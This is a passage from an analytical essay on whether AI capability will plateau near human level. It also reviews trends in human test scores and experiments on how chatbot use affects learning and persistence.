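| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two components, each logistic | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two components, each a flexible spline | 512 | 23 |
| Two components, each exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

The logistic curve's good score is weaker evidence than it appears. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to minimize this same error, measured in minutes, which depends mostly on the few newest models. METR instead fits the logarithm of the time horizon, which treats predicting two minutes instead of one as being as serious as predicting 200 instead of 100. The logistic curve also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two, and every curve was scored on the same data used to fit it. Ge and colleagues acknowledged these problems and called for tests on later data. The logistic curve's typical error was five minutes, but it missed the corrected estimate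 for Opus 4.6 by more than eight hours.

The date of an inflection also depends on the scale of the vertical axis. A logistic curve in hours has a point where it stops getting steeper, but on a logarithmic axis the same curve starts as a straight line and only bends downwards, so it has no inflection. The ceiling doesn't depend on the axis, because if progress stops at the level of a particular model, it stops there on every scale.

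The two-component model is the more interesting part of the paper. Ge and colleagues suggested that AI had grown through two separate technologies, each with its own S-curve. One was the base model, which learns from text. The other was reasoning, which developers began to add in 2024. They multiplied the two:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here h is the time horizon, b is the quality of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning (zero for models without it), and the two γs set how much each contributes. Since b and r are multiplied, rapid progress in reasoning can keep the time horizon climbing after the base model has levelled off. In the fit, base models reach their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

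Ge and colleagues also proved a general result about multiplying S-curves whose inflections come one after another. It implies that growth should slow in stages before it stops, unless a new technology is added, although the combined curve can look like one long exponential. If three technologies each improve by a factor of 2.7 a year, together they multiply capability by about 20 a year. That factor drops to 7.4 when the first technology levels off and to 2.7 when the second does, and capability plateaus when the third does.

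METR's record had been showing faster progress. The doubling time for AI time horizons was 196 days from 2019 onward, but 89 days for models since 2024 on the new tasks. Part of that acceleration may come from measuring tasks by how long they take humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that, for an AI, tasks hardly get harder between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025. The rise from two hours to twelve or more came later, in a range where longer tasks are harder for AIs, so it is better evidence against a plateau than the earlier gains.

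None of this rules out a plateau at a higher level, and Ge and colleagues presented theirs as a plausible alternative, not a firm prediction. They were right that a smooth exponential may consist of separate breakthroughs and that no curve can show whether another one is coming. But this also means that the claim that breakthroughs will end near human level needs support from something other than a curve.

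### Learning from people

Language models begin by learning to predict text that people wrote. A perfect predictor of human writing would presumably write only as well as people do. This is the most natural reason to expect a ceiling near human level in particular.

Even an AI that only imitated human writing would not be limited to what one person knows. Its training text comes from doctors, lawyers, programmers and historians, and no individual knows what all of them know. If the AI learned everything in that text, its knowledge would be closer to humanity's combined written knowledge than to any single writer's, but it might still be unable to do anything that none of those writers could.

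The main reply is that developers no longer train models only to imitate. In reinforcement learning on checkable results, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the methods behind the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to know a solution in advance. The model needs only an occasional success to learn from and a checker it can't fool. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of noughts and crosses, where programs can learn an optimal strategy by playing repeatedly against themselves. The rules determine who has won, so a human teacher's skill doesn't limit what the programs can learn.

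The reply works where something like the rules of a game can determine success. Tests do this for software and proof checkers do it for mathematics, but no program can quickly grade a choice of research topic, a biography or a merger plan. According to Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review story on METR's update, reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

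People usually have to judge work of this kind, and a model trained to satisfy them may stop improving once they can no longer tell good work from better. That ceiling could still be above what people can produce, since many readers who could never write a great novel can recognise one. Developers could also train on the eventual results of open-ended work, such as whether a research programme succeeds, although each result might take years instead of seconds. The fact that models learn from human work is therefore a poor argument for a general plateau, but a reasonable argument that progress will level off, or at least be long delayed, in some kinds of work.

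### Shortages of data, money and energy

Other arguments for a ceiling are based on resources that AI developers could run out of. Ge and colleagues argue that base models have leveled off because making them larger is prohibitively expensive, and they note that much of the earlier progress came from adding data. Use of a new training method can grow quickly while it takes up a small share of the budget, but not once it takes up most of it. Such shortages would make progress follow an S-curve, rising quickly and then leveling off.

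Spending on AI is already growing at a rate that can't last. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. Another year of growth at that rate would bring the median to almost $800,000 a day.

It is much harder to explain why the money would run out just as machines reach human level. The price of chips is unrelated to the abilities of the human brain, so a shortage of money could stop progress at that level only by coincidence, and it could also stop progress at any other level.

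Human wages might limit investment in AI, but only in machines that merely match people. An employer has no reason to pay more for an AI than for a person who does the same job equally well. However, a machine that finds a drug no chemist could have found is worth more than a chemist's salary.

Energy is the resource whose limits can be calculated from physics. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, starts from the rule that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.87 × 10^−21 joules. He estimates that a switch in a modern computer uses about 10^−17 joules, several thousand times more. By his figures, the brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10^−15 joules per calculation. He concludes that physics allows an ordinary device to compute as much as a brain, but that conventional computers would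 need a great deal of energy to go far beyond that.

Machines can be much larger than a brain and use far more power, though. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses as much power as 100 million brains. Even if its computers were a thousand times less efficient than brains, it could do as many calculations as 100,000 of them. However, nobody knows how efficiently a machine could turn calculations into intelligence.

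### An upper limit on intelligence itself

Intelligence might also have an upper limit that no amount of data or energy could raise. Hutter took this possibility seriously, partly because the intelligence scale he developed with Legg has a maximum score, which AIXI achieves.

Games illustrate what an upper limit on intelligence would mean. In noughts and crosses, a child can learn perfect play, and a computer a billion times faster can do no better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to its end, but the search is so long that real programs only get closer to it. If the world consisted entirely of chess, intelligence would have an upper limit but could keep rising toward it indefinitely. Hutter thought the real world was vastly richer than chess, and possibly rich enough that intelligence has no upper limit.

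An upper bound on intelligence matters for the limited singularity only if people are already near it. Hutter asked whether they might be, since behaviour that seems irrational often makes sense once the person's goals are clear. "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out," he wrote. He saw no good argument that humans should be close even to the biological limit. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and nothing in that sequence suggests that it ends with humans.

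If people were already near the maximum possible intelligence, machines could surpass them only in speed and available information. Hutter imagined outsiders recording a society of such machines and playing it back in slow motion, which would let them follow what was going on. The quality of thought would have reached a plateau, but a company that could buy a century of first-rate thinking and have it done in a week would hardly notice the limit. Small differences near the top might also still matter a great deal, much as a fraction of a second decides a race.

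Hutter also thought an intelligence explosion implausible with a fixed supply of computing power, even if algorithms improved. This is a reason to doubt the software-only explosion that Davidson considers possible. But Hutter gave only a brief judgement, without a calculation, and because it concerned an explosion, it is weak evidence about how far slower improvement could go.

Takahashi's survey of possible futures, first published in Japanese in 2018, includes an "upper-bound scenario" in which machines designed by humans never reach human level, so AI stops at a lower level than in a limited singularity. The machines fall short because they never become able to handle a wide range of situations without instructions. Autonomy is one of six constraints that Takahashi says could decide between his scenarios, and this scenario depends mainly on it. He found no physical law that would prevent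 a machine from matching the brain if the mind is a product of the brain's connections, which leaves cost and engineering difficulty as the obstacles.

Takahashi's "ecosystem scenario" comes closer to a limited singularity. In it, improvement stops before any machine can dominate all the others, and people come to depend on a network of many AIs that nobody can switch off, much as they depend on the internet or the power grid. He allowed that these AIs could be below, at or above human level. His other constraints, such as the time that physical experiments take and the speed of light, limit how fast machines can improve or react, but they give no particular reason for a plateau near human level either. He also observed that the computation a problem requires often grows exponentially with its size, so extra computing power brings only logarithmic gains. That would make progress slower and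 more expensive, but this alone would not stop it.

### Proofs and benchmarks

By the end of 2026, AI had gone well beyond individual human experts in at least one field. In November, thezvi reported in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been unproven since 1859. The first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

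A person took part in that proof, so it shows what people and machines can do together more clearly than what machines can do alone. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), describes a case with less human involvement. The decades-old question is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed part of that space into itself. An unreleased Claude model found a counterexample, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. Claude Fable 5.2, a released model, also solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

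These results rule out a general plateau. The models had no earlier proof to imitate, and they succeeded where everyone who had worked on the problems had failed. The results are also of a kind that a computer can check.

The broader benchmark record shows no levelling off either. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record. GPT-5 had scored 150 fifteen months earlier. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the new record was ahead of the trend. The index has no human score, so it can't show how far a model is above or below people. But any plateau in the abilities that benchmarks test should make the yearly gains shrink, and they haven't shrunk.

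### Work that no program can mark

Epoch AI also tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. None of them met the standard it expects of an employee on any task, it reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (17 November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent against that standard, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

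The test is small, and a research group's own employees set a high bar for comparison. But its results fit the argument about training. A model that can't tell that a person's report is better than its own is a poor substitute for a human judge, and without a reliable judge, reinforcement learning gets little useful feedback.

METR's November update found the same weakness in different tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and do not predict a plateau. They expect its capabilities to keep improving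 quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

A gap can widen while both sides are rising, so it is weaker evidence for a plateau than it may seem. The best available figures on practical work come from OpenAI, which estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These are a company's estimates about its own products, but they show rapid improvement at a level still below that of its staff, rather than the levelling off expected in a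 plateau.

Naam reads the same data more pessimistically. He calculates that if an AI has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, it can manage tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. On METR's benchmark, Mythos Preview had reached four hours at that success rate by early 2026. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, likewise objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that METR's graph covers only software. These are good reasons not to assume that an AI with a time horizon of 16 hours can do two days of anyone's job. They concern how long a real task AI can complete and how fast that length is growing. Neither Naam nor Marcus shows that the growth has stopped.

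Only one of the two kinds of limited singularity, the uneven plateau, is still possible, and so far it is a hypothesis about the future. Machines now trail people at judgement but are far ahead at some problems with checkable answers. A single round of Epoch's test can't show whether their judgement will level off. If Epoch repeated the test with each new generation of models, an uneven plateau would appear as scores that stayed near the employees' standard while the index kept rising.

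An uneven plateau might also be temporary. If AI research consisted entirely of work that programs can check, machines could get far ahead of people at it and then look for ways to improve their own judgement. The plateau would last only if that search required the judgement they lacked. The failed test designs at METR suggest that at least some AI research requires such judgement, while the rising success rates at OpenAI suggest that the share of research machines can't do is shrinking.

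## How human abilities were changing before AI chatbots

Average scores on intelligence tests rose for most of the twentieth century, and in several countries they have since levelled off or begun to fall. Many of these falls began years before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first widely used AI chatbot. Despite these changes in test scores, graphs of the singularity and the limited singularity usually show human intelligence as a flat line.

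### The Flynn effect

Ordinary IQ scores don't show this rise, because testers keep resetting the average to 100. The political scientist James Flynn systematically documented the rise, now called the Flynn effect, in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites two large meta-analyses that put it at about three IQ points a decade over the past century. *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* gives the same figure for the United States and seven or eight points a decade for some other countries.

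A gain of three IQ points a decade adds up to thirty in a century, so the average person of the 1920s would have had an IQ of about 70 by today's norms, lower than about 98 per cent of people now. If the scores measured only intelligence, half the adults of that time would have been less intelligent than almost everyone alive today, which is hard to believe.

The rise was uneven, which helps to explain it. *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) reports that scores rose most on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar abstract problems. A typical question shows a grid of nine shapes with one missing and asks which shape completes the pattern. Scores for accumulated knowledge rose less and seem to have levelled off around 1987. The psychologist Arthur Jensen pointed out that the gains were no larger on the tests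 most closely tied to general intelligence, and concluded that people had become more familiar with tests or that the tests had become worse measures of general intelligence. Flynn also doubted that younger generations necessarily had greater mental ability.

Other proposed causes, such as better nutrition, more education and less lead in the blood, would have made people really more able. Both sides may be partly right. Someone who has spent years at school sorting things by abstract rules has learned a useful skill, even if it does nothing for memory or judgement. If the thirty-point rise in scores overstated the gain in intelligence, a three-point fall may also overstate the loss.

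### Brothers in Norway

The best evidence on why scores began to fall comes from Norway, where many men take a standard IQ test at 18 or 19 as part of their assessment for national service (Conversable Economist, 2019). In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg of the Ragnar Frisch Centre for Economic Research in Oslo studied the scores of men born from 1962 to 1991. Average scores rose at first, then fell among men born after 1975.

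Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared brothers to test whether the national average score fell because the mix of families had changed, either because less able parents were having more children or because of immigration. If so, the younger of two brothers born ten years apart should not tend to score lower, since both have the same parents. If something in schools or daily life was lowering scores instead, the younger brother would have had more exposure to it and would tend to score lower.

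Differences between brothers showed the same rise, turning point and fall in scores. In a later summary, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) stress that these brothers had the same mother and father, which rules out a genetic explanation. They also note that men with low scores had fewer children than others.

Marginal Revolution's *Is the reversal of the Flynn Effect environmental?* (2018) mentions that later-born brothers tend to score lower. But a constant birth-order disadvantage can't explain why younger brothers gained in the earlier years and lost in the later ones, because it would push scores the same way in every period.

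The comparison does not identify the environmental cause, which may be the test itself. If a vocabulary test contains words that have gone out of use, younger brothers will do worse on it even if they are just as able. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports a sharp drop in Norwegian conscripts' arithmetic and vocabulary scores from the mid-1990s. One group of researchers attributed the drop to outdated vocabulary questions and people's reliance on digital tools for calculation, while another study suggests that changes in what the test measures may explain much of the pattern. The explanation involving digital tools is an early version of the decline scenario, but it concerns only one skill and much simpler machines.

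Scores have fallen elsewhere too. Dworak and colleagues cite drops of 2.0 points in Finland from 1997 to 2009 and 3.8 points in France from 1999 to 2009, though the French figure comes from small samples. In nine studies that found a decline, scores fell by 0.4 to 4.3 points a decade.

### Crabtree's slow genetic decline

In "Our Fragile Intellect" (2013), Gerald Crabtree, a geneticist at Stanford University, proposed a genetic decline that would be too slow to show up in three decades of Norwegian data. He estimated that intellectual ability and emotional stability depend on between 2,000 and 5,000 genes, so random mutations have many chances to damage them. He argued that hunter-gatherers who made poor decisions often died before having children. Farming and town life protected such people, so natural selection removed fewer harmful mutations. Crabtree estimated that everyone alive today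 probably carries at least two harmful mutations that arose in the past 3,000 years.

Nobody can test this directly, because no scores exist from 3,000 years ago. The argument also assumes that selection has become too weak to remove harmful mutations. But many mutations that harm the brain also harm health or fertility, so selection still acts against them. Town life also brought new problems that rewarded intelligence. Counting mutations doesn't show how much each one matters. Some researchers have blamed recent falls in IQ on new mutations passed on by older fathers, but *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* questions whether there is any substantial effect.

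Even if the hypothesis were true, it would make little difference here. If mutations had lowered IQ by 15 points over 3,000 years, the loss would average 0.05 points a decade. The Flynn effect raised scores by 3 points a decade, sixty times as fast. In seven years, less than a third of a human generation, AI went from GPT-2, which could barely keep a story coherent, to settling famous open problems in mathematics.

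### Mixed results in the United States

Dworak and colleagues looked for a similar reversal among American adults. Between 2006 and 2018, 394,378 people answered reasoning questions as part of a free online personality survey. The researchers used the same 35 questions throughout and added 25 more in 2010 and 2011, mostly about mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes, but each person answered only some of the questions. The researchers then compared people of the same age, for every age from 18 to 60, who took the test in different years.

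The table converts their average yearly changes into IQ points per decade.

| Type of question | Unadjusted | Adjusted for education and gender |
|---|---|---|
| All 35 original questions | −2.0 | −3.5 |
| Completing patterns of shapes | −1.4 | −2.1 |
| Continuing letter and number series | −1.8 | −2.9 |
| Verbal reasoning | +0.3 | −1.1 |
| Three-dimensional rotation (2011–2018) | +4.5 | +2.0 |

Dworak and colleagues counted a change as large if it matched the original Flynn effect of three points a decade. The overall fall passes that threshold only after scores are adjusted for education. People who took the survey in later years had more education, but they scored lower than earlier participants with the same level of education. This can happen without anyone becoming less able. If a student who would once have stopped at secondary school goes to university, and is better than the average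 school-leaver but weaker than the average graduate, the averages of both groups fall. The adjusted figures may therefore exaggerate the decline, while the unadjusted figures may understate it because later participants had more schooling.

The participants were also volunteers who found the survey through search engines, social media and psychology websites. About 65 per cent were women and over a third were at college. The kind of person who takes an online personality test could easily have changed over thirteen years. In Northwestern University's *Americans IQ scores are lower in some areas higher in one* (2023), Dworak said that lower scores did not show lower mental ability and that people might just be "getting worse at taking tests". The improvement in rotation counts equally against a general loss of effort and a general loss of intelligence, since either should lower scores on everything.

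### Literacy, numeracy and school performance

Intelligence tests are meant to measure core cognitive capacities such as attention, working memory and reasoning. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, measures more practical skills. About 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies took part in its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, according to the OECD's *Editorial* on the survey. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares the results for 27 of these countries and economies with those from a first round held between 2011 and 2017.

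Literacy improved in two countries, stayed about the same in 14 and fell in 11. Numeracy improved in eight and fell in seven. Finland's literacy score rose by 15 points, while Lithuania's fell by 28 and Korea's by 23. Poland's fell by 31, but the OECD advises caution with that result because many people there answered in unusual patterns.

Some of the decline came from changes in the population, since older people and immigrants tend to score lower. When the OECD reweighted the 2023 results to match each country's earlier mix of ages, genders and immigrant backgrounds, Austria's loss in literacy shrank from 11.9 points to 5.6, but the correction was modest in most countries. The test format also changed, from one that about a quarter of first-round participants answered on paper to one that everyone took on a tablet in 2023, although a trial suggested that the results were comparable.

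The averages hide a growing spread in scores. Literacy fell among the weakest readers in 16 countries, and the gap between the top and bottom tenths of adults widened in 17. In Japan, for example, the weakest readers did worse than before while the strongest did as well.

Schoolchildren's results have fallen more consistently. The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The 2025 round covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. OECD (2026) reports that average scores in member countries fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics between 2015 and 2025. Students of that age typically gain about 20 points in a year of school. Türkiye's scores, however, rose strongly in all three subjects over the decade.

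The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that science scores peaked in 2009 and reading scores in 2012. Mathematics scores stayed near their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply. Pandemic school closures do not explain the differences between countries well. Sweden did not close its schools in the spring of 2020, but its reading score fell by about 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica had no significant change, although it closed its schools for around 20 weeks.

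PISA results don't affect students' grades, so a fall in scores could mean that students are trying less hard. In most countries, students reported making less effort in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. The share of hasty readers, who answer simple questions quickly and wrongly, rose from almost 7 per cent in 2018 to 11 per cent in 2025. Other evidence counts against this explanation. OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* finds that reading scores often fell more among students who took the reading test first, when they were fresh, than among those who took it second. Students were also slightly less likely than before to give the same answer to every item in a questionnaire, a common sign of inattention.

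Reading scores fell most on questions about long texts, which fits a loss of either the ability or the willingness to concentrate. PISA can't easily separate the two, but the difference may be small in practice, because a student who can follow a long argument but never does will learn little from one.

### Separating an AI effect from the earlier trend

Chatbots cannot have caused the Norwegian and American declines or the drop in PISA scores up to 2022, because these happened before anyone used them. The same is true of nearly all the change in adult skills, since the OECD finished its second adult survey in 2023. Older technology could still have contributed. *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, an account of the results by OECD education director Schleicher, lists screens among the likely causes, along with less reading for pleasure and more absence from school.

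PISA 2025 is different because its students had access to chatbots. Those who said they did not use AI to draft their writing assignments outperformed those who said they did, but weaker students may be more likely to ask for help. Another way to look for an effect is to compare the falls in scores before and after 2022. The table's last column shows what would have happened if scores in each subject had kept changing at their average pace from 2015 to 2022.

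| Subject | Change 2015–2022 | Change 2022–2025 | Expected change 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −14 | −14 | −6 |
| Mathematics | −13 | −9 | −6 |
| Science | −7 | 0 | −3 |

Reading fell eight points more than expected and mathematics three points more, while science stopped falling. If chatbots caused the extra loss in reading, it is unclear why science, which also requires reading, held steady. The pandemic, which began when these students were 10 or 11, could also explain the loss, as could absence from school. The share of younger pupils who missed school at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7 per cent in 2019 to 14.8 per cent in 2023.

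The answer also depends on which years count as the earlier trend. OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) describes the 15-point fall in mathematics between 2018 and 2022 as a record. That is almost four points a year, compared with three a year afterwards, so by this comparison the decline in mathematics slowed after chatbots arrived. National averages can't show whether chatbots affected the decline, because other things in students' lives were changing at the same time. Experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI can come closer, because both groups have lived through the same changes.

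## What experiments show about handing thinking to AI

Suppose a student does a term of mathematics homework with a chatbot. Marking the homework would measure how well the student performs with the chatbot. An exam on the same topics without it would measure what the student learned. A test of long division, which the student mastered years ago and now leaves to the chatbot, would show whether an existing skill had survived. Tests of attention and working memory would measure core cognitive capacities. The student could do better on the homework but worse on the exam, and neither result would show whether working memory had changed.

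News reports tend to merge the four, as in the South China Morning Post's *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026). Psychologists use a more neutral term, cognitive offloading, for using any external tool, even a shopping list, to do mental work one would otherwise do oneself.

### Performance with the tool

AI usually improves the work that people do with it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites studies in which AI helped call-centre staff resolve 15 per cent more problems, consultants complete 12 per cent more tasks and programmers finish an assignment 56 per cent faster. The least experienced workers generally gained most. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial with about 106,000 participants. Breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut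 the work of reading scans by 44 per cent.

The improvement isn't automatic. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez also reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. In other experiments, wrong suggestions from AI made doctors less accurate, even those who had taken a course in AI literacy.

None of these figures measures what people could do without AI. A call-centre worker who resolves 15 per cent more problems with it may be learning the job faster than before or not learning it at all.

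### Learning while using it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest tests of learning, conducted in the autumn of 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or computers.

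The classes differed only in how they practiced. Some had just their textbook and notes, while others had either GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor ran on the same GPT-4 model but was given the correct solutions, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

Practice marks were 48 per cent higher with GPT Base than with the textbook alone, and 127 per cent higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the textbook group averaged only 32 out of 100 on the exam, so GPT Base lowered its users' scores by about five marks. The margin of error on that drop runs from about one mark to ten.

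Bastani and colleagues concluded that the main problem was students using GPT Base as a "crutch". The message students sent it most often was "What is the answer?" Its mistakes might also have misled them, since it was right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems. But students did not do significantly worse on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning. If the researchers' explanation is correct, a more accurate chatbot would not have helped students learn.

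Students with GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. Each exam came right after the practice, so the trial can't show whether the loss lasted until the end of the school year.

Shen and Tamkin looked for a similar effect in 52 adults who already programmed, most of them for seven years or more. Participants did two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant running on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

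The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50 and 67 per cent, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check what an AI has written. The AI group also did not finish significantly faster, partly because some members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

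Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
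| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People in the bottom half of the table scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. But these groups are tiny, and their members chose their own way of working. People who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway.

InfoQ quotes a developer, Tom Smykowski, who made the fair objection that the experiment measures how AI affects learning new things, not programming ability in general. The same article mentions earlier Anthropic research in which AI cut task time by up to 80 per cent when developers already had the relevant skills, so AI may help experts while hindering learners.

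People can also learn less when they use AI for research. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people read up on a topic with either Google or an AI and then had to advise a friend without any technology. The AI users had spent less time learning and had learned less, and their advice was shorter, more generic and less helpful. Google users had to open several pages and put the information together themselves, which the AI did for the other group.

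Records from online platforms cover much longer periods than experiments do. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT was released, students spent far less time on the kinds of problem that AI can easily do for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. The supervised results rule out the possibility that students had simply become quicker.

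*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of AI-style practice tended to improve more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite competitions. Among newer users who reached one of these competitions, the ICPC, those who shifted more towards that style even tended to do better in contests without AI. The paper attributes this to selection, because competitions that ban AI admit people who have learned from it and exclude those who have relied on it to do their practice. Neither finding comes from an experiment, so other changes in how people studied may have contributed.

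### Giving up after the help stops

People can also do badly at something they know how to do because they stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. In two of them, participants solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant had each solution in advance, so participants could get it just by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The other experiment had the same design but used reading comprehension questions.

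Each session took about 15 minutes. Participants could skip any problem, and since wrong answers carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues treated a skip as a sign of giving up. The table shows the results on the final three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
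| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by copying the assistant's answers. The rule removed 26 per cent of the control group and only 3 per cent of the AI group. In the repeat, the researchers replaced this rule with a short test beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping became too small to distinguish from chance.

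A few minutes with an assistant that gives answers seems to lower performance right afterwards, by a modest amount in the better of the two fractions experiments. The evidence on persistence is more mixed, since it is clear for reading but not for the repeated fractions test. Skipping is also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. But a participant paid a flat fee who has just lost a useful tool might also skip a problem out of irritation, which would soon pass.

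Participants attempted the final problems immediately after losing the assistant, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether AI's effect on their results lasts for hours or days. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim, in an agency report carried by the South China Morning Post, that AI had worsened those results "in the long run".

Another weakness of online experiments is that participants may use AI when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies on one platform, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a different platform and recorded screens. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help, but any who did would have made some of the figures for unaided work too high.

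### Hints instead of answers

In the repeated fractions experiment, 61 per cent of the people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, almost exactly the same as the control group, and skipped problems no more often than that group did.

The remaining 12 per cent are a reason for caution about concluding from this that hints are harmless. They said they had not used the assistant at all, so their practice was much like the control group's, yet they solved 89 per cent of the final problems, against the control group's 77. The assistant can't have caused that difference. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though all the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems beforehand. The hint-seekers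 may have differed from the answer-seekers in the same way.

The Turkish trial of GPT Tutor provides better evidence, because students did not choose which version they got. GPT Tutor did almost none of the harm that GPT Base did. It more than doubled students' marks in practice but produced no extra learning.

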